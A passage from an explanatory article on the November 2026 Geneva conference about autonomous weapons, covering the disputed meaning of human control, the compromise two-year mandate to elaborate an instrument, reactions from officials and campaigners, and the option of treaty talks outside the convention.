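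The text creates no new legal duties. Türkiye insisted on this before agreeing to the text, and Russia told the United Nations meeting that states should choose their own forms of human control. If they do, one state could require human approval for every shot while another counts a half-second veto as control, and both could say they follow the text.

### The Geneva conference of November 2026

The convention's members met from 16 to 21 November 2026 to decide what to do with the report. Seven states, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, proposed negotiating a binding agreement. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to the Reuters report *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (The News International, 2026). Some formal meetings were cancelled because Russia objected to the rules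 of procedure.

States ended the talks with a compromise, agreeing to spend two years on the "elaboration" of an international instrument. Some countries had objected to the word "negotiate", the conference's president, Julien Thöni, told AFP (*Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, The New Indian Express, 2026). The expert group will write the instrument and recommend its legal status, possibly as a binding protocol.

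Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement and said the path to a binding instrument was still open. The result fell well short of the binding treaty that UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted by the end of 2026. Stop Killer Robots, the campaign coalition, called the mandate "watered-down", and the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. A diplomat from a country that supports new laws told Reuters the result was "disappointing but could have been much worse".

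That diplomat's view seems fair. The new mandate is at least for an instrument, while the old one was only for elements of a possible one. But any member, including the states that opposed binding rules in November, will still be able to block the result in 2028.

Supporters of a treaty could bypass the states that oppose it. Anews reports that in October, 163 states backed a resolution in a UN General Assembly committee calling for negotiations on an instrument. The Assembly doesn't need consensus. Some observers and former military officers also want states to consider talks outside the convention. States used that route to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, but the United States, Russia and Israel joined neither treaty. A treaty made the same way might not bind the United States, which operates C-RAM.
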